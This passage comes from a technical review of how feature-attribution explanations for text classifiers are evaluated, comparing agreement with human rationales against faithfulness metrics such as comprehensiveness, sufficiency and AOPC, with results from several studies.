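Before fine-tuning, the open models' accuracy on e-SNLI was between 31% and 38%, close to chance for a task with three labels. Llama-2 and Llama-3 answered "entailment" more than 80% of the time. An attribution to the correct label therefore often explained an answer the model didn't give. Even a perfect attribution method might have found little connection between that label and the words people highlighted.

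As accuracy improved during training, gradient times input matched the human rationales more closely. For Llama-2 on e-SNLI, the correlation between accuracy and F1 during training was 0.98. The method and the highlights stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from changes in the model. This suggests that some of the low scores before training came from the first cause, a model that wasn't using the evidence people used. The correlation is weaker evidence than 0.98 suggests, because anything else that changed steadily during training would also correlate with F1.

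In a test similar to comprehensiveness, Fayyaz and colleagues then masked the words each method selected and counted how often the model's prediction changed. They also masked the words people had highlighted, which helps separate the other causes. The table shows the results for Llama-3 after fine-tuning.

| Words masked | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 28.3% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
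| Top words by attention | 29.7% | 11.3% | 10.7% |
| Top words by gradient times input | 46.0% | 14.0% | 18.8% |
| Words people highlighted | 51.0% | 18.0% | 22.3% |
| All words | 81.3% | 29.7% | 73.2% |

Attention does badly on e-SNLI by both measures. Its F1 against people is 0.286, barely above the 0.265 for random words, and masking its top words changes the prediction about as often as masking random ones. Masking the human-highlighted words has a much larger effect. If the F1 were low because the model relied on different words than people do, masking attention's top words should have had a large effect. The most likely explanation is therefore the second cause, that attention missed words that mattered to the model.

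On MedicalBios, by contrast, masking the human-highlighted words changes 22.3% of predictions, while masking everything changes 73.2%, so the model can usually find the occupation from the rest of the biography. Before fine-tuning, masking the same words changed 40.5% of Llama-3's predictions. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that further training taught the models to use more cues. An attribution that spreads its scores over those cues would match the human highlights less well but still describe the model accurately.

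The masking test can't establish whether those extra cues are good reasons, so someone has to read the words and judge them. If they include "SpR", the human rationale was incomplete, but if they include "His", the model has learned something people would reject. Masking also produces strange sentences, and that strangeness may itself change a model's answer.

### Articles, claims and formatting tokens

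Brandl and Eberle tested the words that models select when prompted on longer and more difficult texts. The current version of their study uses four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. Each model first classified a text. When its answer was right, the researchers asked it which parts of the text supported the answer and used Cohen's kappa to compare its selection with the human rationale.

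The sentiment task used sentences from SST, with Danish and Italian translations of one of its two subsets. For RaFoLa, the prompt defined one sign of forced labour and asked whether a news article contained evidence of it. For Climate-Fever, the model had to mark words in five Wikipedia snippets as supporting or contradicting a claim. The table shows the range of scores across the four models.

| Task | Average tokens per text | Agreement with people (kappa) |
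|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, English | 21 | Mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Forced labour: abusive working and living conditions | 945 | 0.19–0.27 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Climate claims | 200 | 0.12–0.24 |

Length explains only part of the pattern. The climate snippets are much shorter than the news articles but have some of the lowest scores. Within the forced-labour task, overtime and violence have obvious keywords, such as "hours" and "sexual", while the words people marked for abuse of vulnerability include "workers" and "labour", which are common throughout the collection.

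Language mattered too. On the Danish sentences, Mistral's kappa was 0.32 and Gemma's 0.33, although both models still classified the sentences well.

The climate scores look better given that the annotators' agreement with each other averaged a kappa of 0.36, while Gemma reached 0.24 against their combined rationale. The comparison is rough because the models' scores cover only the snippets they classified correctly. Still, much of the mismatch may come from uncertainty about what the right highlights are, which a study with one annotator per text couldn't have shown.

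Gemma had the highest agreement with people overall, but it was often poor at detecting forced labour. Its macro F1 for abuse of vulnerability was 0.25, the lowest of the four models. Because the researchers asked for words only after a correct answer, the agreement scores don't cover the cases where Gemma was wrong.

Brandl and Eberle also computed attributions with LRP and gradient times input for the sentiment and forced-labour tasks. They left out the climate task because there is no clear way to apply gradients to a collection of separate statements. They compared the attributions with human rationales by masking tokens and by examining which kinds of token each selected, but didn't calculate kappa between the two.

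When models were asked to select words, masking their selections lowered the probability of the correct answer relative to the alternative at least as much as masking the human highlights did, especially over the first 10% of tokens masked. LRP was more effective than gradient times input in this test, but worse than the models' own selections at finding the first few tokens that mattered most.

This comparison favours the human and prompted rationales. They are unranked sets of words, so the researchers ranked them by repeatedly masking whichever words lowered the model's probability most, but kept the attributions' own rankings. The effect was smaller when the researchers masked the words in the prompted rationales in random order. The test therefore shows that the prompted rationales contain influential words, but not that a model can rank them better than LRP.

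The clearest difference was in the kinds of token selected. The next table shows the share of formatting tokens among the top 5% of tokens in articles about abuse of vulnerability.

| Model | Human rationale | Model's own selection | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 2.9% | 3.3% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 2.4% | 1.7% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3 | 2.8% | 2.3% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 1.8% | 1.4% | 6.2% |

LRP also selected news agencies, photographers' names and pieces of web addresses. Many of the highest scores went to structural tokens, such as the marker for the start of the text. People and prompted models selected descriptions of what had happened to the workers, often as complete phrases. Stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") made up 34% to 39% of the human selections and 12% to 25% of LRP's. Part of the mismatch therefore arises because people tend to mark a whole phrase where an attribution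 method selects a few words.

LRP selects formatting tokens less often for Gemma than for the other three models. Formatting makes up 11.8% of the tokens in the RaFoLa articles. If Brandl and Eberle counted formatting the same way in the articles and in LRP's selections, the rate is below chance for Gemma and above chance for the other three.

According to Brandl and Eberle, the models need the structural tokens for internal processing. If so, LRP's scores may be accurate, and the mismatch with people would come from the model using tokens that people don't. But a start marker appears in every prompt, so it can't by itself explain why the model answers "yes" for one article and "no" for another. A photographer's name varies between articles, so the model could have used it as a clue. Masking only such names and checking whether the answer changes would help show whether the model relied on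 them or LRP overstated their importance.

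## Whether agreement with people shows that an explanation is good

If an attribution method gives a photographer's name a high score, a comparison with human rationales counts that as an error, even if the model did use the name. Researchers who rank methods this way assume that a good attribution would have matched people. They rarely spell out why, but the reasoning has to run roughly as follows:

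1. An accurate model uses the evidence that people use.
2. Human rationales record that evidence.
3. A faithful attribution for an accurate model will therefore match the human rationales.
4. So if two attributions differ, the one that matches the rationales more closely is better.

The argument works if its two starting assumptions are exactly true. Suppose a classifier labels "A slow start, but the acting is truly superb" as positive because of "acting", "truly" and "superb" and nothing else, and the annotator highlights just those words. Her highlights are then a correct record of what the classifier used, and any attribution that departs from them is wrong. (Nobody would need the attribution, of course, because the highlights would already explain the model.)

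The conclusion fails if the assumptions are only roughly true. Suppose the classifier relies on "acting", "superb" and "but", while the human rationale marks "acting", "superb" and "truly". An attribution that selects the three words the classifier relies on is perfectly accurate, yet its token F1 is 0.67, while one that wrongly selects "truly" instead of "but" has an F1 of 1.00.

Evaluations nonetheless often measure plausibility, which is how well an explanation agrees with people. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023; XAI means "explainable AI") cites a review of 312 papers that introduced explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common of the review's twelve criteria.

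### Accurate models that use other evidence

Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, imagine a model that predicts cancer from the hospital's name in a radiology report because its training data were biased. Suppose, for example, that a report reads "Northfield Hospital: irregular nodule in left lung", and that most of the Northfield patients in the training data had cancer. A radiologist highlights "irregular nodule". The table compares two possible models and two possible explanations.

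| The model relies on | The explanation selects | Faithful? | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| irregular nodule | irregular nodule | Yes | 1 |
| irregular nodule | Northfield Hospital | No | 0 |
| Northfield Hospital | Northfield Hospital | Yes | 0 |
| Northfield Hospital | irregular nodule | No | 1 |

The F1 depends only on what the explanation selects. If the model relies on the nodule, the faithful explanation scores higher, but if it relies on the hospital's name, the unfaithful one does. A researcher can't tell which is the case without knowing what the model relies on, which is what she wanted to learn from the explanation. Checking the model's accuracy doesn't help much, because a model that uses the name could do very well on test reports from the same hospitals.

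Dai and Goebel consider the hospital's name a good rationale here because it correctly shows what the model learned and gives the reader reason not to trust the diagnosis. They prefer to grade rationales by how accurately a model can predict from a small share of the words. This measure doesn't penalise the faithful explanation, but its scores depend on which hospital the data come from, so the name would score well at Northfield and badly at a hospital the model had never encountered.

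An experiment on images, though artificial, shows that a neural network can give right answers without relying on anything a person would highlight. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, took an untrained network that classified about 0.1% of photographs correctly. They then altered each photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, to raise the network's score for the correct class. The network classified 99.96% of the altered photographs correctly, while a trained version classified 72.2% of the originals correctly. No annotator could have marked the evidence the untrained network used, because people couldn't see the alterations. The experiment is artificial because the alterations were computed from the network itself and the correct labels.

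Wang and Wang's other experiment is less convincing. They used a linear classifier of handwritten digits and a metric called the Pointing Game, which checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside a box around the digit. By changing the weight of one corner pixel, they cut the metric from 100% to 0% while the classifier's accuracy stayed at 79.51%. However, the change added the same amount to every digit's score, so the corner pixel had no influence on which digit the classifier chose. The metric fell partly because they explained one digit's score at a time instead of the difference between two digits' scores.

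Text classifiers that no one has tampered with also use evidence that people don't mark. The fine-tuned models that Fayyaz and colleagues tested could usually still identify an occupation when the words people had highlighted were masked.

### What people leave out of their rationales

Even a careful annotator with clear instructions records a justification for a label, which may leave out something that influenced her.

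Jacovi and Goldberg, who had earlier argued for separating plausibility from faithfulness, describe a fictional film review in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). The reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is "only disappointed" that it is so short. The review is classified by a model with the two-part design of Lei and colleagues, in which one network selects words and another predicts from them. In this example, the selector has learned to copy human rationales. In the training data, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed". People avoid citing "Iran" as a reason because doing so would look prejudiced.

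The selector can therefore detect "Iran" and pass only "disappointed" to the predictor, which wrongly answers "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the answer to "positive". The highlight looks like one a person would choose, and it accurately shows the predictor's input, but a reader would conclude that the system had merely misunderstood "disappointed". Agreement with human rationales is least informative about evidence that people would be embarrassed to cite, and auditors are often looking for such evidence.

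The example is invented, but Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether selections in real systems could carry hidden signals. They trained a separate network to guess a system's answer from the positions of the highlighted words alone. On film reviews, it guessed correctly 69% of the time for the system of Lei and colleagues and 54% for FRESH, which trains its selector and predictor separately. Chance would give 50%. As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions. Positions could also be linked to answers if praise and complaints tend to come at different points in a review.

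The proposed remedy reverses the order. The model first predicts from the full text, the selector then picks words that support the prediction, and a final check confirms that the model gives the same answer from those words alone. This guarantees that the words support the answer, but not that they were the main reason for it. If the model predicts "negative" mainly because of "Iran" but would also predict it from "disappointed" alone, the selector can pick "disappointed" and pass the check without revealing the role of "Iran".

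### The objection that plausible explanations mislead

Jacovi and Goldberg object to pursuing plausibility on ethical as well as technical grounds. People sometimes explain in order to persuade, but someone who asks for an explanation of a model's decision wants to understand it, and may need to find out that it is wrong. A system designed to convince them has a different purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg compare a plain explanation of a wrong decision to an innocent mistake, and a persuasive one to a lie. They propose instead to show people what the model did and let them decide whether it was reasonable.

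Jin and colleagues recommend against using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanations in any system that might have wide or critical use. They argue that its appeal comes from confusing the evaluation of explanations with the evaluation of predictions. Human labels are a sensible standard for predictions because the model is supposed to reproduce human judgement. An explanation should be judged against the model's own decision process, which human highlights don't describe. They compare an explanation method to a telescope, which nobody would judge by how closely its images match what people expected to see.

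Jin and colleagues are mainly concerned about misleading explanations, their term for plausible explanations of wrong predictions. If researchers keep a model fixed and choose the method that gives the most plausible explanations, the explanations of its wrong predictions become more plausible too. In two medical imaging tasks, Jin and colleagues had earlier found no significant difference in plausibility between explanations of correct and incorrect predictions. A plausible heat map would therefore not have helped a doctor judge whether the diagnosis was right.

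This objection applies more to some overlap scores than to others. A heat map that covers a tumour looks reasonable whether or not the model has graded the tumour correctly. In sentiment classification, the human highlights support only the correct label. If a classifier labels the example review negative, the most convincing explanation is "slow start", which shares no words with the human highlights, so its F1 is 0 and choosing methods by overlap wouldn't reward it. The objection also applies to hate-speech detection, because the same insult can support either "offensive" or "hate speech".

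Suppose the chance that a doctor accepts a model's advice depends on how plausible its explanation is, and plausibility is unrelated to whether the advice is correct. Jin and colleagues also prove that the doctor and the model together can't then be more accurate than the better of the two alone. For example, if the model is right 90% of the time, the doctor is right 80% of the time, and she accepts 70% of the advice whether or not it's correct, together they are right 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 87% of the time. The proof doesn't cover a doctor who rejects bad advice because of something she noticed in the scan herself.

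### What agreement is still good for

One reply to these objections is that explanations have to communicate, and a reader may get more from familiar evidence. If faithfulness tests can't distinguish "superb" from "truly superb", the complete phrase is probably better to display. Resck and colleagues defend plausibility partly on these grounds, citing the view that when two methods are equally correct, the one that agrees more with people may be preferable. This defence works only if the two methods have been shown to be equally correct.

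Plausibility is also an imperfect guide to how well an explanation communicates. Jin and colleagues accept that plausible features can make an explanation understandable, but give an example that is understandable without them. A model identifies a bee from the flower it is sitting on, and the explanation highlights the flower and names it in words. A person can understand this explanation even though a flower is a poor reason to call something a bee. Text attributions already show the relevant words, so one that highlights "Northfield Hospital" is as easy to understand, despite being equally implausible.

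The stronger argument for measuring overlap is that it can help to audit a model once separate evidence, such as a known-answer test, has shown that the attribution method is faithful. Wang and Wang argue that a mismatch should then count against the model, not the explanation. From a low F1, the developer of the cancer model could infer that the model uses something radiologists don't. She would still have to read the highlighted words, because the model might be using a legitimate sign that the radiologist missed. A high F1 would be some reassurance that the model uses medical evidence, at least on the reports that radiologists have annotated.

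Jin and colleagues similarly propose using plausibility as an intermediate step. They would measure how strongly it correlates with something a user wants to detect, such as whether a prediction is correct. A method would do well if its explanations looked reasonable for correct predictions and odd for wrong ones. Their earlier tests of 16 methods on brain-tumour grading found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4, too weak to help much in judging an individual patient's prediction. Even a high correlation wouldn't establish faithfulness, because Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong would score extremely well.

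### Training models to match human rationales

Training either the explanation method or the model can raise an overlap score. If only the explanation method learns from human highlights, a higher score shows that it has become better at imitating people, but the cancer model would still use the hospital's name. If the method is a fixed calculation, such as gradient times input, training for agreement can only change the model. Jin and colleagues accept that this may help the model learn better features, but they don't count it as progress in explanation.

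Attention is harder to place, because it is both part of the model and the explanation that researchers score. *Disagreeing Rationales* tests a method from Eilertsen and colleagues called supervised rational attention (SRA), which trains one of BERT's 144 attention heads to match human highlights. If *a*ᵢ is the attention on token *i*, *r*ᵢ is 1 for a highlighted token and 0 otherwise, and *n* is the number of tokens, training minimises

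label loss + 10 × (1/*n*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)².

The other 143 heads have no such constraint. The table compares SRA on HateXplain with a baseline from Mathew and colleagues.

| Measure | Baseline | SRA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.698 | 0.696 |
| Token F1 against people | 0.411 | 0.651 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.424 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.160 | −0.013 |

SRA trains attention to match human highlights, and token F1 then measures how well that attention matches them. The large gain in F1 therefore mainly shows that the training worked and carried over to new posts. This would be useful to someone who wanted to predict human highlights, but it doesn't establish that the classifier relies on the highlighted words.

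The two faithfulness measures give different results. SRA and the baseline have about the same comprehensiveness, so by that measure SRA's explanation is no more faithful. SRA's sufficiency is much better, so the words it selects are enough on their own to support its answers. Training may have made the classifier depend more on the highlighted words, or SRA may select plain insults, which might be enough for almost any hate-speech classifier. Giving SRA's selected words to the baseline would help distinguish these possibilities.

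The baseline was also trained on human rationales, in graded form, so the table compares two ways of using them and doesn't show how a model performs without them. The details of training matter a great deal. Two versions of SRA that used graded rationales with different loss functions scored 0.474 and 0.681 on token F1. A version trained on "random" rationales scored 0.635, nearly as high as the one trained on the majority's highlights. The paper defines random rationales as randomly sampled tokens but doesn't specify whether they came from the whole post or only from words that somebody had marked. If they came from the whole post, which words people highlighted can explain very little of SRA's score. Each figure also comes from a single random seed, and the difference in accuracy is about four posts in 2,000.

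Explanations that matched people's more closely didn't reliably get better faithfulness scores. Masked rationale prediction first trains a model to fill in hidden parts of the human rationales and then trains it on the labels. In the HateXplain comparison, this method had a token F1 of only 0.504 but the best comprehensiveness, at 0.479. On the Portuguese dataset, SRA beat it on all three measures.

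### Changing the model and leaving the explanation method alone

Resck and colleagues avoid training the explanation itself. They train the classifier to give the correct class a higher score when it receives only the highlighted words than when it receives random words from the same text. For each text, the added loss is

−log [exp(*g*(rationale)) / Σⱼ exp(*g*(sampleⱼ))],

where *g* is the classifier's score for the correct class, and the samples are the human rationale and, in the main experiments, two random selections. If all three get the same score, the loss is log 3, or about 1.10. It approaches zero as the rationale's score rises above the others. A weight sets the balance between this loss and the usual one for predicting labels, and the researchers trained a series of models with different weights to find the trade-off between accuracy and plausibility.

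They then explained each model with LIME, which had no access to the human rationales. The table shows how their chosen models differ from versions trained only on labels. Accuracy and AUPRC are in percentage points, and a negative change in sufficiency is an improvement.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | AUPRC against people | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
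| HateXplain | BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| HateXplain | Logistic regression | −9.35 | +6.96 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Tweets | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

These gains are much smaller than SRA's, but they are better evidence about the models. LIME measures the effect of deleting words, so a higher score suggests that the classifier now relies more on the words people highlight. This also supports Resck and colleagues' reply to the ethical objection, that they changed how the model decides and never adjusted the explanations to persuade anyone.

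The results should still be discounted somewhat. Resck and colleagues picked the models by eye from plots of the test results, which probably exaggerates the gains. They also report that DistilBERT's improvement on HateXplain rises from 1.1 to 3.3 points if they leave out texts whose explanations already had a perfect score. Those scores could only have fallen, so leaving them out inflates the improvement. Sufficiency improves partly because the added loss trains the classifier on isolated rationales, and the sufficiency test also uses isolated words.

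Higher plausibility came with clearer losses in a direct comparison with the attention-trained model of Mathew and colleagues, which again used LIME for both models. Resck and colleagues' model had the higher AUPRC (73.0% against 72.0%) but lower accuracy (66.5% against 67.5%) and much lower comprehensiveness (0.40 against 0.53). The lower comprehensiveness doesn't necessarily mean that LIME described their model less accurately, because the model may have had more evidence left after the deletions. But it's hard to reconcile with their claim that the method keeps explanations faithful.

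Neither of these comparisons shows whether people find the resulting explanations more convincing. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) tested this with crowdworkers and two older neural networks that weighted each sentence of a film review. One network learned its weights from human rationales and the other didn't. The crowdworkers compared the three highest-weighted sentences from each network on 166 reviews that both had classified correctly. They preferred the rationale-trained network's sentences for 43% of the reviews and the other network's for 20%, and judged the rest equal.

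On reviews that both networks got wrong, the rationale-trained network tended to select sentences supporting the wrong label, while the other network more often selected sentences supporting the right one. Jin and colleagues warn about this pattern. Strout and colleagues call the evidence too limited to be conclusive. The networks' accuracies on the 200 test reviews imply that it came from only about nine reviews.

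## Faithfulness scores and how they go wrong

Because agreement with people can't establish faithfulness, researchers measure how much the model's output changes when they remove words. Many metrics do this. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025) sorts the automatic explanation metrics in 362 publications into 41 groups, which cover faithfulness and other properties. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which ERASER uses, are among the most common for text.

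### The formulas

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of the predicted class for the full text *x*, and let *r* be the words an explanation selects.

comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r*)

In the review "A slow start, but the acting is truly superb", the top three words are "superb", "slow" and "acting" for method A, and "superb", "truly" and "but" for method B. Suppose the classifier gives the following probabilities for "positive".

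| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Review without the top three words | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Only the top three words | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Token F1 against the annotator | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The methods tie on agreement with the annotator, but B does better on both faithfulness scores.

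A's poor sufficiency may be partly an accident. With only A's words, the classifier's input is "slow acting superb", in which "slow" seems to describe the acting, a criticism the original review doesn't make.

Both scores also depend on how many words the explanation selects. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) removes the words one at a time, highest score first, and averages the falls:

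AOPC = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without the top *i* words)]

Suppose removing "superb" lowers the probability to 0.70. Removing A's second word, "slow", then raises it to 0.76, while removing B's second word, "truly", lowers it to 0.45. After one, two and three removals, the probability is below its original value by 0.22, 0.16 and 0.42 for A, an average of 0.27, and by 0.22, 0.47 and 0.57 for B, an average of 0.42. A scores worse because it ranks "slow" second. "Slow" did influence the classifier, by counting against "positive", but only words that support the prediction raise the score.

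DeYoung and colleagues average faithfulness scores over cut-offs at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. In the medical articles they use, 1% is about 48 tokens. In e-SNLI, where a sentence pair averages 16 tokens, 1% and 5% both come to less than one token, so the result depends on rounding.

Like overlap scores, faithfulness scores need to be compared with those for random words. On e-SNLI, attention has a comprehensiveness of 0.105, slightly better than the 0.081 for random words, but its sufficiency is worse, at 0.583 compared with 0.487. Scores can also be negative. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, LIME's sufficiency is −0.154, meaning the model was more confident with LIME's words alone than with the whole passage.

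### Text unlike the training data

Removing B's words leaves "A slow start, the acting is". Ordinary reviews don't read like that, so a classifier trained on them may give an odd prediction for reasons unrelated to the missing words.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be for photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures had survived, so the original network must have failed mainly because the damaged pictures were unlike its training data.

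Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this argument incomplete. They point out that, for a single trained model, removing the words clearly caused the fall, but they object to how its size is interpreted. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's response to unfamiliar input also depends on its random starting weights and training settings.

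They give the example of a BERT model that learns from a dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative. Replacing the only word with a mask token leaves an input that never occurred in training. Suppose "superb" scores 0.95, and the lone mask token scores 0.60 after one training run and 0.30 after another. The comprehensiveness of "superb" is then 0.35 after the first run and 0.65 after the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

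Researchers can reduce the problem by removing words in a way that disrupts the model less. Hase and colleagues compared five removal methods on BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, by removing random words and measuring accuracy. The two methods that lowered accuracy least were hiding words from the attention layers and replacing them with mask tokens. On film-review sentences, replacing embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than using mask tokens did. Deleting words, as ERASER does, lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than hiding them did.

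The fifth way fills each gap with words from a language model and averages the classifier's predictions. Its accuracy was often more than 10 points below the best method's, but accuracy is a poor guide to how familiar its texts were, because the new words can change a text's meaning. If the language model completes "the acting is truly" with "awful", the sentence is ordinary English and the classifier should change its answer.

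### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough fix called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". ROAR uses an attribution method to score the features in every training and test example, replaces the top-scoring features, and trains a new model from scratch on the modified data. If the method found the important features, the new model should be much less accurate than one trained after features were removed at random.

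One test of retraining used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, removing features in that order quickly lowered accuracy, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 had been removed. On photographs, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking in the retraining test. This result may not carry over to text, where neighbouring words are less redundant than neighbouring pixels.

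Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a basic drawback of retraining, which is that the model being tested is not the model that the attributions explained. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", a classifier may have relied only on "superb". When that word is removed, a new classifier can learn to use "wonderful" and be just as accurate, so the correct attribution scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues remove increasing shares of the input to look for the sudden drop in accuracy that should come when the last redundant feature is removed.

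If the highlighted words are masked, a new classifier could also learn from the positions of the masks. Jacovi and Goldberg's test on film reviews showed that the positions of highlighted words can carry some information about the predicted label. Retraining scores may have other biases. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR and a related metric, and advises more cautious benchmarking.

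ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 modified datasets and repeated every training run five times. ROAR evaluates a method over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the explanation of one review is faithful.

### Training on masked text

Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model on texts with missing words before testing it. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Test accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. The different ways of removing words then gave almost the same results.

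The faithfulness scores changed considerably. In the table, the score before each arrow is for ordinary training and the score after it is for training with masked copies.

| Dataset | Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | LIME | 0.82 → 0.75 | 0.20 → 0.27 |
| SNLI | Integrated gradients | 0.34 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.33 |
| BoolQ | LIME | 0.52 → 0.36 | 0.02 → −0.02 |
| BoolQ | Integrated gradients | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.21 → 0.09 |
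| FEVER | LIME | 0.34 → 0.22 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| FEVER | Integrated gradients | 0.18 → 0.14 | 0.10 → 0.05 |

LIME beats integrated gradients in every comparison, but always by less after the new training. On SNLI, its lead in comprehensiveness shrinks from 0.48 to 0.32. LIME computes its scores from texts with missing words, so some of its original lead may have come from fitting the model's odd responses to those texts.

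This repair doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use, because retraining produces a different model. Retraining may also change which words the classifier relies on. A copy of the example review that keeps only "A slow start" still has the label "positive", so training pushes the classifier to use whatever weak clues remain. Hase and colleagues add that the random seed may still influence the scores.

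An alternative, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts without changing the original model. The evaluator predicts the label from the explanation's words. These inputs resemble its training data, but Hase and colleagues object that its predictions may reveal little about the original model.

### Soft removal

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use an attribution only to choose which words to remove. The result would be the same whether B's top three words scored 0.30, 0.22 and 0.14 or 0.90, 0.02 and 0.01. AOPC also depends on how the words are ranked, but not on the size of their scores.

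*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) removes part of every word instead. Their software sets randomly chosen numbers in each word's embedding to zero. If a word's score is *a*, each number is kept with probability 1 − *a* in the comprehensiveness test and *a* in the sufficiency test. With a score of 0.30, "superb" loses about 30% of its embedding in the first test and keeps about 30% in the second.

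They judged the metrics by diagnosticity, which is how often a metric prefers a real attribution to a random one for the same text. They compared normalised versions of the scores across five attribution methods and four datasets.

| Metric | Hard removal | Soft removal |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Soft removal did better on both, but three of the four figures are below 0.5, the rate at which random guessing would pick the real attribution. Ties may partly explain the low figures. These versions of the formulas treat a rise in probability as no change, so two attributions can easily get the same score, and diagnosticity counts a tie as a failure. Soft removal disturbs every word at random and probably produces fewer ties, which could account for some of its advantage. Some of the real attributions may also have been no more faithful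 than random scores.

The result also depends on how the scores are scaled. If B's scores are divided by the largest, "superb" gets 1.00 and loses its whole embedding, and "truly" gets 0.73 instead of 0.22. The ranking hasn't changed, but the test now removes far more of the text. Methods that give many words high scores therefore have an advantage on soft comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan found the same problem in the type of removal score on which HETA did so well.

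Dhaini and colleagues compared eight methods on film reviews, and their results may show the same effect. Their toolkit adopted soft scores because its designers consider them more accurate. With their XLM-RoBERTa classifier, plain gradients and SHAP-I, a version of SHAP that accounts for interactions between words, had the highest soft comprehensiveness, at 0.251 and 0.185. The other six methods scored between 0.089 and 0.119. Plain gradients and SHAP-I also spread their scores over the most words, with a sparseness of about 0.29, compared with 0.42 to 0.51 for the rest. This spread doesn't explain all the results, because plain gradients had the best soft sufficiency and SHAP-I the worst.

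According to that paper's text, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with a reference value, does particularly well on the soft scores. In the results table, however, DeepLIFT ranks seventh of eight on soft comprehensiveness and sixth on soft sufficiency.

Soft removal doesn't fully solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs either. Zhao and Aletras describe it as a form of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. A model trained with dropout may handle embeddings with a few numbers removed, but an embedding with most of them removed is probably as unfamiliar as a missing word.

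### Comparing scores across models

Is a comprehensiveness of 0.25 good? Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the answer depends on the model. They compare two linear models that each add up four features, all equal to 1, with these weights:

- Model 1: 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4
- Model 2: 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2

Both models output 1, and the weights are the correct attributions. Removing model 1's features one at a time, from most to least important, lowers its output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. Model 2's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are correct, but the second scores higher because model 2 relies mainly on one feature.

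The score also depends on how the model combines features. In another of their examples, a model needs only one feature from each of two pairs, so removing one often changes nothing. The best removal order scores 0.60. If the model needs both features in each pair, even the worst order scores 0.65.

An earlier fix, which Zhao and Aletras take from Carton and colleagues, divides comprehensiveness by the fall in the score when the input is replaced with a blank one. If a blank input scores 0.50 in the running example, that fall is 0.42, and B's normalised comprehensiveness is 0.57/0.42, or 1.36. The result exceeds 1 because the words left after removing B's selection include "slow start", which pushes the score for "positive" below that of a blank input.

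Edin and colleagues use the lowest and highest scores that any order of removal could achieve for the same model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

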